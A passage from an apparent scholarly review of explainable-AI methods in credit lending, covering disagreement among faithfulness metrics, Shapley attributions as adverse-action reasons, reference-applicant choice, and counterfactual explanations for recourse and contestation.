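| Sufficiency (low is good) | 20 − 7 = 13 | 20 − 6 = 14 | A |
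| Comprehensiveness (high is good) | 20 − 5 = 15 | 20 − 1 = 19 | B |

Neither explanation mentions the missed payment, yet correcting that entry alone would lower the score by 12. Correcting only the card use would lower it by 3, only the short history by 2, and only the inquiries by 1. An attribution that gives the entries these numbers has an infidelity of zero if the tester removes one entry at a time. But its two largest entries, the missed payment and card use, do worse than both A and B on the other measures, with a sufficiency of 19 and a comprehensiveness of 14.

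The contradiction arises because the entries interact. The missed payment makes a large difference when the other three entries are present, but the missed payment and card use alone produce a score of only 1. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree in this way for a gradient-boosted model, but not for a traditional scorecard, where each entry has fixed points. On a scorecard, the points the tester keeps and the points she removes always add up to the same total, so an explanation that does better on one measure also does better on the other.

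### Disagreement in real models

The same thing happens with trained models. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compares four explanations of why a model classified a film review as positive. The explanations that ranked first and last on sufficiency swapped places on a test that counts how many of the top words one has to delete before the model changes its answer.

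Chan and colleagues also checked how often a real explanation scores better than random numbers on each of six measures. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best, but even on these, the real explanation scored better only about three times in four.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) at the American bank Capital One found similar problems with tabular data, the kind that credit models use. They started with a simple model whose true explanations they knew, and assigned a growing share of those explanations to the wrong cases. A good measure of faithfulness should have given steadily worse scores as that share grew, but only one of the three they tried did. On another dataset, one version of a measure that slightly changes the top-ranked inputs gave random numbers a better score than a real explanation.

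Part of the difficulty is that a fact can be removed in different ways. Basu and Chakraborty either deleted words or replaced them with words from other texts. For one small language model, which judged whether one sentence followed from another, the explanation beat random words 86.4 per cent of the time with deletion and 42.6 per cent with replacement. The same explanation therefore looked faithful when words were deleted and worse than random when they were replaced. The same problem arises with a lender's model, which usually needs some figure for income, so the tester has to choose between zero, the average, a typical approved applicant's income or something else.

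This choice can even determine which explanation method scores best. Yeh and colleagues proved that if the tester removes one input at a time, the method with the lowest infidelity is the one that measures the effect of each removal. If the tester removes random groups of inputs in certain proportions, the best method is instead the one based on Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added.

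Disagreement also occurs outside feature attributions. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that two measures for explanations written by language models disagreed in 48 per cent of cases on one dataset. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* describes a similar sensitivity in tests of which parts of a network perform a task.

The most pessimistic result comes from the decision tree. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues could read the tree's tests directly, so they treated the explanations they drew from those tests as perfect and checked whether four measures, including infidelity, would give them full marks. None did, and the best was 30 per cent off. They concluded that such measures are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". But their result depends on what counts as a perfect explanation. An accurate list of the pixels that the tree checked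 may still be a poor guide to how much the output would change if one of those pixels changed, which is closer to what the measures test.

### One requirement with three choices left open

Shanklin and colleagues think that much of the disagreement is of this kind. They don't attribute it to rival ideas of what faithfulness is, because the measures they examine are all based on how the model's score behaves. They don't attribute it to measurement error either, because the measures define different quantities, so better measurement wouldn't make them agree. They conclude that faithfulness is a single but incompletely specified relation between an explanation and a model.

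Nobody can check whether an explanation is accurate until they know what it claims. The explanation "card use and short history" could mean that the refusal depended on these two facts, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they were enough for a refusal, which sufficiency tests.

To turn an explanation into a definite claim, a tester has to decide which comparisons to make, what counts as agreement and how to combine the results. For infidelity, the comparisons are altered versions of the application, agreement means a small gap between the predicted and actual change in score, and the tester averages the results. For comprehensiveness, the only comparison is the application without the named facts, and agreement means a large fall in the score. Some testers use a correlation between predicted and actual changes instead of an average error. An explanation whose numbers are all double what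 they should be can then get full marks, because a correlation ignores scale.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in this form. Their framework covers feature attributions and lists of selected inputs, and applies only to tests that change the model's inputs. It does not cover counterfactual explanations or tests that retrain the model.

They propose three kinds of grounds for these choices. Explanatory grounds concern the form of the explanation and what it is supposed to explain. For example, a credit letter with four short phrases and no numbers doesn't predict how far the score would move, so its infidelity can't be measured.

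Institutional grounds are the rules about what the decision-maker must disclose. The Bayreuth court ordered a credit bureau to disclose the score but not each item of data. That order settled which comparisons count in measuring faithfulness, although the court wasn't discussing such measures.

The normative grounds for choosing a comparison come from the purposes of the disclosure. In the credit file above, an applicant who can correct only one entry most needs to know about the missed payment, so comparisons that change one entry at a time suit her best. A regulator who suspects discrimination needs to know whether the letter leaves out something important. She could keep the facts named in the letter fixed and change everything else. If the score then changed a lot, the letter would be incomplete.

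These grounds can conflict, and they don't always produce an answer. When Shanklin and colleagues applied them to a bank's method of choosing reasons for credit notices, they could justify some of its choices but had to leave others open.

### Whether "unfaithful" still has a definite meaning

If the measures disagree this much, a lender accused of giving an unfaithful explanation could reply that the accuser merely picked a different test, and that "unfaithful" therefore has no definite meaning.

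Some explanations do badly on every reasonable test of faithfulness. Suppose a refusal letter gives length of residence as the only reason, but the model never uses it. Removing that factor doesn't change the score, so comprehensiveness is zero. Keeping only that factor removes every input the model uses, so sufficiency is about as bad as it can be. If the explanation gives the factor a numerical weight, the weight implies a change in the score that never happens.

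*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) suggests minimum conditions that also catch such cases. Changing the input with the largest attribution should move the output more than an equal change to the input with the smallest, and changing an input with an attribution near zero should barely move it. Clear failures occur in practice. In the film reviews, the four explanations that highlighted words like "a" beat none of the random sets, whether Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other words or replaced them. Some good explanations beat more than 77 per cent of random sets under both methods.

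Many legal disputes will concern less obvious cases. A lender's letter might cite a serious delinquency when card balances contributed most to the decision. The model did use the delinquency, so the explanation may pass a test of the named factor alone. But the American rule against omitting a principal reason calls for a test that also covers important factors missing from the letter, though it doesn't prescribe a formula.

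The objection is stronger where the rules don't specify a choice, such as which income to substitute for the applicant's own. Jacovi and Goldberg would ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular use, rather than simply whether it is faithful, because any explanation simpler than the model loses some information. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting several measures and where they disagree. A lender should also choose its test, and justify the choice, before it sees the results. Otherwise it could keep trying versions of the test until one gave its explanation a good score.

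## Feature attributions used as the legal reasons for a refusal

When an American lender refuses credit because of a complex model's score, it has to explain that score in a letter, in a few short phrases. Feature attribution is one way to do this. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, by Vijayan Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo, sets out a detailed procedure, which the bank later applied to patent.

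### From a score to a sentence

The procedure has five steps:

1. Group inputs that measure nearly the same thing, such as several counts of late payments, into one factor.
2. Choose a reference applicant, a real or invented person whom the model would approve.
3. Divide the difference between the two people's scores among the factors.
4. Rank the factors by their shares.
5. Put the top few into words.

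The third step is easy if the model simply adds up points, because each factor's share is the difference in its points. It is harder when factors interact, because the effect of one then depends on the others. With two factors, Nair and colleagues take the average of two effects:

Share of factor 1 = ½ × {[f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + [f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)]}

Here f is the score, D₁ and D₂ are the declined applicant's values for factors 1 and 2, and A₁ and A₂ are the approved applicant's. Each square bracket is the effect of changing factor 1, with factor 2 held at the declined applicant's value in the first bracket and at the approved applicant's value in the second.

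With more factors, imagine turning the approved applicant into the declined one by switching one factor at a time and noting how much each switch changes the score. The order matters, so the lender repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. Each factor's average is its Shapley value, named after Lloyd Shapley, who devised the formula in 1953 for sharing the gains of a group among its members. For factor k out of m factors, it is:

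φₖ = sum over S of [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [f(S and k switched) − f(S switched)]

The sum covers every set S of factors other than k, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before k. The shares add up to the difference in scores. The lender needs 2ᵐ scores for each refusal, which is 32 for five factors and about a million for twenty. The version with a single reference applicant is called Baseline Shapley. SHAP, a widely used family of methods and software, usually averages over many people instead.

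Nair and colleagues tested their procedure on a neural network they had trained on 50,000 simulated card customers. The declined card applicant mentioned earlier comes from this test. Her chance of default was 29.4 per cent, just over the limit, and the reference applicant's was 1.6 per cent. The age of her credit history accounted for most of the gap, which was 3.24 in log-odds, and recent inquiries accounted for nearly all the rest, so a lender giving two reasons would name those.

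The fifth step requires some judgement. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a card's limit, balance and utilisation (the percentage of the limit in use) as one factor, because any two of them determine the third. A large share for this factor doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low, so someone has to check the applicant's record and decide which reason the lender should give.

### An applicant whose letter names the wrong factors

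Shanklin and colleagues see a good reason for dividing joint effects between factors, since the lender would otherwise count the same effect in full for each one. But they also describe an applicant whom dividing them would mislead. Her short credit history and high card utilisation together add 4 to her log-odds of default, but either one alone adds nothing. A delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in her file, bringing the total to 9.5.

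The short history adds nothing in the half of the possible orders where it comes before the high utilisation, and adds 4 in the half where it comes after. Its Shapley value is therefore 2, and so is that of utilisation. The delinquency and the inquiries have the two largest values, so a notice that gives two reasons lists those.

The original example has no cut-off. Suppose, as an addition to it, that the lender refuses anyone whose total is above 6.

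| Factor | Shapley value | Named in a two-reason notice? | Total if only this factor is corrected | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | No | 5.5 | Approved |
| High card utilisation | 2 | No | 5.5 | Approved |
| Delinquency | 3 | Yes | 6.5 | Refused |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | Yes | 7 | Refused |

She is still refused if she corrects only one of the factors named in the letter, but she is approved if she corrects either of the others. She would also be approved if she corrected both named factors, which would bring the total down to 4. But if the credit bureau has recorded her utilisation wrongly, that error alone caused the refusal, and the letter gives her no reason to look for it. A notice with four reasons would list every factor in this example, but most models have more factors than a notice has room for.

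Every number behind this letter is correct, but the legal phrase "principal reasons" is ambiguous. It could mean the factors with the largest shares of the score or the factors whose correction would help most, and the regulation doesn't specify which. Shanklin and colleagues don't recommend ranking factors by how much correcting each one alone would help, because this fails in the opposite case. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place. The ranking would then attribute none of the penalty to either factor, while Shapley values would divide it between them.

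### Choosing the reference applicant

The reference applicant in the Wells Fargo example is much safer than she needed to be to qualify. In log-odds, the 25 per cent limit is −1.10 and the declined applicant is at −0.88, so the declined applicant missed the limit by 0.22. The procedure explains a gap of 3.24, about fifteen times as large, and most of that gap is between someone who barely qualifies and an excellent customer.

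Her three inquiries in the past year added about 1.01, and the paper's plots suggest that each counts about equally, so one fewer would probably have been enough for approval. But the letter would give the age of her credit history as the main reason, and she can only wait for that to improve.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cut-off. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application, and the CFPB's comparison with people who narrowly passed fits that purpose. Nair and colleagues allow this choice too, but point out that the line between approval and refusal is itself an estimate, and that a bank might find it hard to explain why it compares different customers with different people.

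Even if refused applicants must be compared with people who narrowly passed, the reasons given can depend on which of those people are chosen. Sudjianto and Burakov compared each refused applicant in their simulation with 50 people just below the risk limit. They first picked the 50 at random, then picked those whom the model's trees sorted most like the applicant. The leading reason changed for 32 per cent of refusals. The most common change was from delinquency to card use, for 11 per cent of applicants, while 5 per cent changed from card use to delinquency.

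The simulated applicant with a serious delinquency and 53 per cent card utilisation has an oldest account of more than 24 years, compared with an average of under seven years in the random comparison group. Against that group, the age of her credit file contributes 0.40 towards refusal, second only to the delinquency, so a two-reason letter would cite the length of her credit history. This accurately reflects the model, because the simulation makes newer files less risky among people who use much of their credit, but she would naturally take it to mean that her history was too short. The contribution of file age disappears when she is compared with similar people. Sudjianto and Burakov chose her because her leading reason changed unusually sharply, so she is not typical.

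### Inputs that overlap

Grouping inputs can also change the reasons given. Nair and colleagues' second applicant had an 85.8 per cent chance of default and several late accounts. When they kept the ten inputs separate, the number of accounts at least 30 days late made up 31 per cent of the gap, the amount overdue 29 per cent and the age of her credit history 26 per cent. A letter with two reasons would have mentioned late payment twice and left out her credit history. When they combined the late-payment inputs, those made up 76 per cent and credit history 30 per cent, so the letter would have included both. (The shares can add up to more than 100 per cent because other factors counted in her favour.) A lender could likewise move a factor down the list by splitting it into enough inputs.

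Grouping is also meant to prevent impossible combinations of values. To compute Shapley values, the lender has to score mixtures of the two applicants, with some values from one and some from the other. If it switches the balance but not the utilisation, the mixture describes an applicant who could not exist. The training data contains no such applicants, so the model's score may be arbitrary, but it still enters the average.

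Sudjianto and Burakov could measure this because they wrote the true risk formula for their simulation. They always switched whole groups, and the model's typical error on the mixtures was 0.24 to 0.27 in log-odds, about the same as for real refused applicants. The average gap to be explained was 1.48, so grouping seems to have kept this problem fairly small, although the error could still reorder two factors with similar shares.

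Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove that in an extreme case two models can score every real applicant identically but have different SHAP values. In this case, two inputs are always equal in real life. A developer can change how the model scores people for whom they differ without changing any real person's score, because no such people exist. But the SHAP values will change because they depend on those imaginary people, so the reasons given to real applicants can change too.

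### Splitting the log-odds or the decision

Nair and colleagues prefer to divide the gap in log-odds because models are often simpler on that scale, though they say the same procedure works on the probability of default. The two scales can give different answers. In an example from Sudjianto and Burakov, an applicant's log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4, depending on something unknown, so the average is 2. The corresponding probabilities are 50 and 98 per cent, and their average of 74 per cent is only 1.05 in log-odds.

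The choice can reverse the reasons in a letter, as an extension of Shanklin and colleagues' example shows. Suppose the applicant's cut-off of 6 corresponds to the Wells Fargo limit, a 25 per cent chance of default. Her chance of default is then about 92 per cent. Dividing this probability among the factors with the same Shapley formula gives about 26 percentage points each to short history and high utilisation, 22 to the delinquency and 18 to the inquiries. The two factors the first letter left out are now the main reasons.

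The lender could also divide the decision itself among the factors, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. Short history and high utilisation then get five twelfths each, and the delinquency and the inquiries get one twelfth each. The last two add only 5.5 together, so they can't cause a refusal without the first two.

All three calculations are exact and use the same applicant, reference and model, but they explain different things. Dividing the log-odds among the features explains why her score was high, whereas she wants to know why she was refused. A lender whose policy depends on a probability and a cut-off should at least check whether its reasons stay the same on a different scale.

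### Other methods give other reasons

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) is one of the best-known alternatives to Shapley values. It makes many slightly altered copies of an application and runs the model on each one to get a score. It then fits a simple linear formula to the scores, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients in this formula are the explanation. They depend on the number of copies the user chooses and on how quickly the weight falls with distance from the original.

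LIME describes how the model behaves close to the applicant, while SHAP compares her with other people. Nair and colleagues rejected LIME for credit notices because an approved applicant may be far from a declined one, so a straight line fitted around one may be inaccurate for the other.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, applied four explanation methods to the same person and the same model, which predicted income from twelve inputs. One version of SHAP gave a large weight to the first input, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most weight to the ninth. Bordt and colleagues argue that because the methods measure different things, whoever explains the decision can choose which thing to measure. They therefore accept that, as an expert might object, the methods shouldn't be expected to agree.

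They also compared different models using the same explanation method. Two models trained on the same diabetes data made the same prediction in 94 per cent of cases, but their SHAP values could differ considerably even for a patient who received the same prediction from both. With breast cancer data, the SHAP values of a model that was 96 per cent accurate were hard to distinguish from those of a model trained on random labels. These illustrations use standard datasets and don't establish how often two methods would produce different reasons for a credit notice.

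### Irrelevant inputs can rank above relevant ones

Shapley values can also mislead when nobody disputes what the model does. *Explainability is Not a Game*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, proves this with a small decision tree. A college uses the tree to predict how many extra-curricular activities a student will take up, from zero to seven. The prediction is one for every honours student. For other students, it depends on their field of study and whether they come from an urban household.

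One example is an honours student from an urban household who studies science. Her honours status alone determines the prediction, because changing her field or household would make no difference. Yet honours status has a SHAP score of exactly zero, while the two irrelevant inputs have nonzero scores. The calculation includes cases in which her honours status is treated as unknown, and these average in predictions for students without honours. Honours status raises the prediction in some of these comparisons and lowers it in others, and here the effects cancel out. If the predictions for non-honours arts students are changed, honours status becomes her top-ranked input, even though the model treats honours students as before.

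The Wells Fargo version uses a single reference person, which avoids averaging over a population but can still rank the features wrongly. For example, the same student can be compared with an arts student from an urban household who has no honours and a prediction of seven. Switching honours status first lowers the prediction from seven to one, and switching the field then changes nothing. Switching the field first lowers the prediction from seven to zero, and switching honours status then raises it to one. Averaging the two orders gives −2.5 for honours status and −3.5 for field of study, so the field ranks higher even though it is irrelevant for the first student.

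The article also reports results for every yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no inputs, apart from the two that always give the same answer. At least one of the faults it lists occurs in more than 99 per cent of them. The worst fault, in which every relevant input scores zero and every irrelevant input gets a nonzero score, never occurs in functions this small. "Irrelevant" is used in a strict logical sense, meaning that the input can't change the outcome as long as the decisive inputs stay as they are. Someone who defines importance as a difference from the average person could accept some of these results, but a refused applicant probably couldn't, since she would be told to worry about something that made no difference to her case.

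### What an applicant can conclude from one explanation

Someone who reads that high card use counted against her will want to conclude that paying off her cards would help. Günther and colleagues ask when an explanation supports such a conclusion. They imagine a person who knows what type of model the lender uses and what score it gave her. The explanation is informative if it rules out some of the ways the model might score other people. Otherwise, she learns nothing from it about the model's behaviour beyond her own score.

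SHAP is provably uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. One applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and on its scores for people who share at least one exact value with her. A deep enough tree can put each of the other people into a tiny region and give them any score without changing her SHAP values. If the depth is limited to K questions in a row, the tree has at most 2ᴷ regions, so the explanation does exclude some possibilities. Similar results hold for several other methods, including those that report how the score responds to very small changes in the inputs.

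These theorems show how much a reader needs to know before she can infer anything from a true explanation, not that the explanations are false. Lenders do limit their models. The trees in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation were at most four questions deep, although the whole gradient-boosted model is much more complicated than any one tree. The test for being informative is also easy to pass, since ruling out a single pattern of scores can be enough, so an explanation that passes may still be of little use to the applicant. Günther and colleagues suggest adding information about how stable the model or the explanation is, which credit notices don't contain.

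### When the explainer has something to lose

Bordt and colleagues argue that these ambiguities are especially harmful when the two sides want different things. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want the tool to work, so they can try several explanations and keep the most useful one. But when a bank refuses an applicant, she may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so the bank would prefer one that she can't use.

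The law aims to help people contest a decision or do better next time, which requires a true explanation. But according to Bordt and colleagues, a complicated model has no unique "true reason" for its output, only several defensible summaries. The bank chooses the model, the explanation method and its settings, and the comparison data. It can therefore arrive at a convenient explanation without saying anything false, and an outsider can't easily prove that a different explanation would have been more correct.

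An artificial dataset of two groups, which one might think of as men and women, illustrates how the choice of comparison group can change the explanation even when the model stays the same. SHAP attributed the result almost entirely to one input when it compared a person only with members of her own group, and almost entirely to the other input when it compared her with everybody.

People often trust each other's explanations because they expect to deal with each other again, and someone who keeps giving false reasons gets found out. A refused applicant usually gets only one letter, so they have little chance to notice a pattern of false reasons. Researchers have also shown that explanations can be made to hide a model's use of a protected trait.

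Bordt and colleagues considered whether an independent examiner could solve the problem. She would need to submit cases to the model, which would let her test its decisions for discrimination directly. They conclude that she should ignore the bank's explanations. This is good advice for a regulator, but it doesn't help the applicant, who can't run the model and still needs to know what to check in her file. An examiner with access to the model could also catch letters that cite factors it never used.

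The argument shows that lenders have the opportunity and a motive to select explanations in this way, but not that they do so. American lenders also have less freedom than it suggests, because they may not leave out a principal reason. But that rule can't restrain them much where which reasons count as "principal" depends on the lender's own choice of reference applicant, grouping and scale.

### The case for careful attribution

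Defenders of attribution reply that these choices can be made well, and that the results are then accurate enough. The broadest test of lenders' tools gives them some support. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess 2023), a study conducted with the American non-profit FinRegLab, evaluated products from seven companies, including H2O.ai, Fiddler and Zest AI, along with open-source tools. The companies applied their tools to the same four credit models, which ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. Four of the companies also supplied their own models. The data came from a credit bureau and covered a representative sample of American consumers between 2009 and 2017.

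The researchers asked whether the tools reliably found the inputs that mattered to the model's decisions, whether different tools found the same ones, and whether the results were useful, for example to a consumer trying to get approved. They also examined tools for detecting discrimination and for managing the risk that a model fails. In all three areas, some tools identified relevant information about the model's behaviour, but no tool was best at everything. Blattner and Spiess concluded that much depends on how people set up and monitor the tools. Attributions can therefore be useful in lending, but a lender can't show that its letters are accurate merely by naming the software it bought.

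Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation gives the defenders more precise support. With the comparison group fixed, the fitted model and the true risk formula gave the same leading reason for 93.2 per cent of refusals. When the model was replaced with one built in either of two other software packages, the leading reason stayed the same for 94 to 97 per cent. So the leading reason is fairly stable across similar, accurate models if the lender holds everything else constant. This is more reassuring than the diabetes example, in which Bordt and colleagues compared two very different kinds of model.

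A lender can also build its model so that the explanations make more sense. Nair and colleagues constrained theirs so that more late payments, more inquiries or a shorter credit history could never lower the estimated risk. An applicant who knows about this rule can be sure that fewer inquiries would not count against her. The rule would also prevent a 24-year credit history from counting against someone merely for being long. With the rule, the Wells Fargo model was slightly more accurate on new cases than an unrestricted one.

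These replies deal better with the charge that attributions are unstable or arbitrary than with the charge that lenders can choose among them. The 93.2 per cent agreement holds only while the comparison group is fixed, and changing the group altered the leading reason for almost a third of the same refusals. A careful attribution can accurately answer the question the lender has chosen. But for Shanklin and colleagues' applicant, an accurate division of the log-odds still produces a letter that omits both of the factors that would each have got her the loan if she had corrected it alone.

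## Counterfactual explanations, recourse and the right to contest

A lender could avoid sending such a letter by telling the applicant what would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this as a general way to explain automated decisions. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it turned her down because her annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her the loan if she had earned £45,000. She can understand this without knowing how the model works, and the lender doesn't have to reveal the model.

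Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that gives the values of certain inputs that led to a score, and other values for those inputs that would have produced a different score if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the two sets of values are as close together as possible. Wachter and colleagues hoped that such statements would help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result later.

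### How a computer finds the smallest change

To produce the explanation, a computer searches for an altered application x′ that would have passed and that differs as little as possible from the real one:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f is the model's score, y′ is the score the applicant needed and d is a measure of distance. The first term is large when the score of the altered application x′ is far from y′, and the second is large when x′ differs a lot from x. In practice, the computer finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to y′.

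The distance adds up the changes in all the inputs, after dividing each change by how much that input usually varies:

d(x, x′) = sum over k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, the median distance between people's values and the middle value. Suppose it is £10,000 for income and two years for time in a job. A pay rise of £15,000 then counts as a distance of 1.5, the same as three more years in the job. Using this kind of distance also tends to change only a few inputs, so the result fits into a sentence.

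The choice of distance measure can greatly change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then looked for changes that would have brought each student's prediction to the average. For one student with an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, using ordinary squared distances produced an exam score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. Using the formula above left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9.

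The network also used race, because models trained on these data tend to be biased against black students. The explanations for the two black students in the example included being white, while those for the three white students, scored by the same network, included only the exam. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that the absence of race from a counterfactual is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

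### Three true explanations of one refusal

For the applicant that Shanklin and colleagues describe, a short credit history and high card utilisation together add 4 to her log-odds of default but nothing separately, a delinquency adds 3, recent inquiries add 2.5, and the lender refuses her because the total of 9.5 is above 6. At least three counterfactual explanations of her refusal are true:

| What would have had to be different | New total | What she would probably do |
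|---|---|---|
| Lower card utilisation | 5.5 | Pay off her cards, or check the recorded balance |
| A longer credit history | 5.5 | Wait |
| No delinquency and no recent inquiries | 4 | Check both entries, then wait |

None of these includes an unnecessary factor. In the third, the lender would still refuse her if the delinquency alone or the inquiries alone were missing. How the lender measures distance determines which of the three is the smallest change.

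Suppose the credit bureau has recorded her utilisation wrongly. The first explanation would lead her to the error. If the lender sends the third instead, she will check the delinquency and the inquiries, find that both are correct, and probably conclude that the refusal was sound. The lender will have misled her by what it left out, even though everything it told her was true. Wachter and colleagues saw that one counterfactual could be too narrow and suggested giving people several varied ones, but the lender would still choose which ones.

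### Assumptions behind the advice

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan identify four assumptions that make such explanations look more useful than they are.

One assumption behind counterfactual explanations is that a change in an input corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant who learns that he needs a higher income might move to a better-paid job, but the move resets his length of employment. If the model also uses length of employment, the lender may refuse him again even though he did what it told him. If he waits for a pay rise in his current job, he may need a smaller rise than the lender named, because his length of employment grows in the meantime. A lender that mentions only income gives him no reason to stay in that job.

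Lenders also assume that they can compare different inputs on one scale. They usually base this scale on how much each input varies in their own data, which doesn't measure how hard a change would be for a particular applicant. On one lender's scale, $5,000 of income might equal a year of employment, while on a competitor's, $10,000 would. Suppose an applicant would qualify with either $8,000 more income or one more year in her job. The first lender would tell her that she could qualify with another year in her job, and the second that she could qualify with more income, even if their models treated her identically.

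If a lender uses a scale based on effort and always names whatever is easiest to change, it will never name race or age. An applicant whose refusal depended on one of these may then believe that the result was under her control.

The third assumption is that nothing outside the model matters. Someone who is about to take a job with better health insurance shouldn't turn it down to build up more time in her current job. The lender could give better advice if it knew about her health, her family and her plans, but collecting that information would invade her privacy.

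Finally, the advice is useful only if the model stays the same while the applicant follows it, and lenders regularly retrain their models. Wachter and colleagues suggested that a lender could promise to honour its explanation for a set period. Even a fixed model may favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant who stays too long loses the benefit. The lender also has to decide which outcome to explain. An applicant might learn how to qualify for an expensive loan but not that a different change would get her a cheaper one, and Barocas and colleagues note that a lender could choose to explain how to qualify at the interest rate that earns it the most.

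Most of these problems affect an applicant who is deciding what to do next. They matter much less if she wants to show that the lender has already made a mistake. Wachter and colleagues treat inputs as independent partly because a clerk who mistypes an applicant's income doesn't also change her length of employment. A later change to the model also doesn't affect whether the earlier decision was right. The choice of scale still matters because it determines which inputs the explanation mentions.

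### Recourse and contestation

Recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision next time. Contestation means showing that a decision was wrong so that the decision-maker reverses it. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote distinguish both from justifying the model as a whole, which depends on the model's record across many people.

Someone who seeks recourse accepts the decision, and the organisation usually wants her to succeed, whereas someone who contests a decision suspects a mistake that the organisation may prefer her not to find. Huang and Grote count a decision as contestable if the person has information good enough to start a review, even if it is not good enough to overturn the decision.

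They argue that a single counterfactual can't serve both recourse and contestation. Recourse requires inputs a person can change, such as savings, while contestation tends to concern inputs the decision-maker should not have used, such as race. The argument is convincing for discrimination but not for mistakes in a file. If the lender tells the four-factor applicant about her card utilisation, she can use that information for recourse, by paying off the cards, or for contestation, by proving that the recorded balance is wrong.

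### Which mistakes a counterfactual can reveal

Huang and Grote discuss three kinds of faulty decision, the first of which is discrimination. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, was at the centre of a lawsuit over personality tests used in hiring for low-skilled service jobs. His case depended on the counterfactual that he would have got an interview with better test results. But he also needed to show that his illness had lowered his results and was irrelevant to the work, and he had reports from earlier jobs to support this. Another applicant with the same counterfactual might have no such reports.

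If changing only an applicant's race would have got him the interview, that fact alone is a good basis for demanding a review, but it is hard for him to find out. In an example from Huang and Grote, the smallest change that would have got Kenji hired is another year of experience, but he would also have been hired if he were white. They argue that he may rely on the second fact even though it isn't the smallest change. An employer that reports only the smallest change would never tell him about it. Some discrimination appears only when characteristics are combined, as when being white or being male makes no difference alone but being a white man does. The number of combinations to check grows quickly, from seven for three yes-or-no characteristics to 1,023 for ten.

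In the second kind of case, the model is accurate in general but wrong about a particular person. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have predicted this if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual shows the pattern the model applied to him, and his diagnosis explains why it doesn't fit. To contest the prediction on this basis, he has to know about diet, anaemia and his own disease, and he has to receive this counterfactual rather than one about, say, his sleep.

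The third kind is a mistake in the data or the arithmetic. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records wrongly show too much debt for her income. If the bank tells her the debt-to-income ratio she needed, she can calculate her own and see that she already meets the requirement. If it tells her about something else, she learns nothing about the error. Huang and Grote would instead have the bank show her its record and ask whether it is correct. This finds the wrong figure more reliably, but she still needs something like a counterfactual to know whether correcting it would change the decision.

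### An error somewhere nearby

A review may leave the refusal in place, so a stronger question is what would oblige a lender to reverse it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, answer it by holding decision-makers to their own standards. They compare three decisions:

- Normatively correct: approve if y = 1
- Epistemically correct: approve if p(x) > τ
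- Actual: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

y is 1 if the applicant would repay, p(x) is the true chance of repayment among people with her features x, and τ is the lender's cut-off. The lender knows neither y nor p(x), so it has to use the model's estimate, p̂, and the features in its records, x̃. Either may be wrong.

Suppose a lender requires a 75 per cent chance of repayment, and 70 of a hundred applicants with the same features would repay. Refusing all hundred is epistemically correct, because their 70 per cent chance is below the cut-off, but normatively incorrect for the 70 who would have repaid.

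Freiesleben and colleagues then rank the grounds for contesting a decision from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What is wrong | What can support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | The decision doesn't match the facts, such as whether she would repay | Relevant evidence that the model left out |
| Epistemic | The decision doesn't follow from her true features and the cut-off | Wrong input values, or disagreement among equally good models |
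| "Somewhere contestable" | A decision about her or someone similar is epistemically incorrect | Counterfactuals or Anchors, with a correct rule of thumb |
| "Somewhere inaccurate" | The model's estimate for her or someone similar is wrong | LIME, with a correct rule of thumb |

Explanations reach only the two lowest levels, and only when a person combines them with a rule of thumb that happens to be right. For counterfactuals, the rule is that very similar people should get the same decision. In a model built from German credit records, one refused applicant would have been approved if he had asked for 1,382 marks instead of 1,344. If both requests deserve the same answer, one answer must be wrong, but it could be the approval rather than the refusal.

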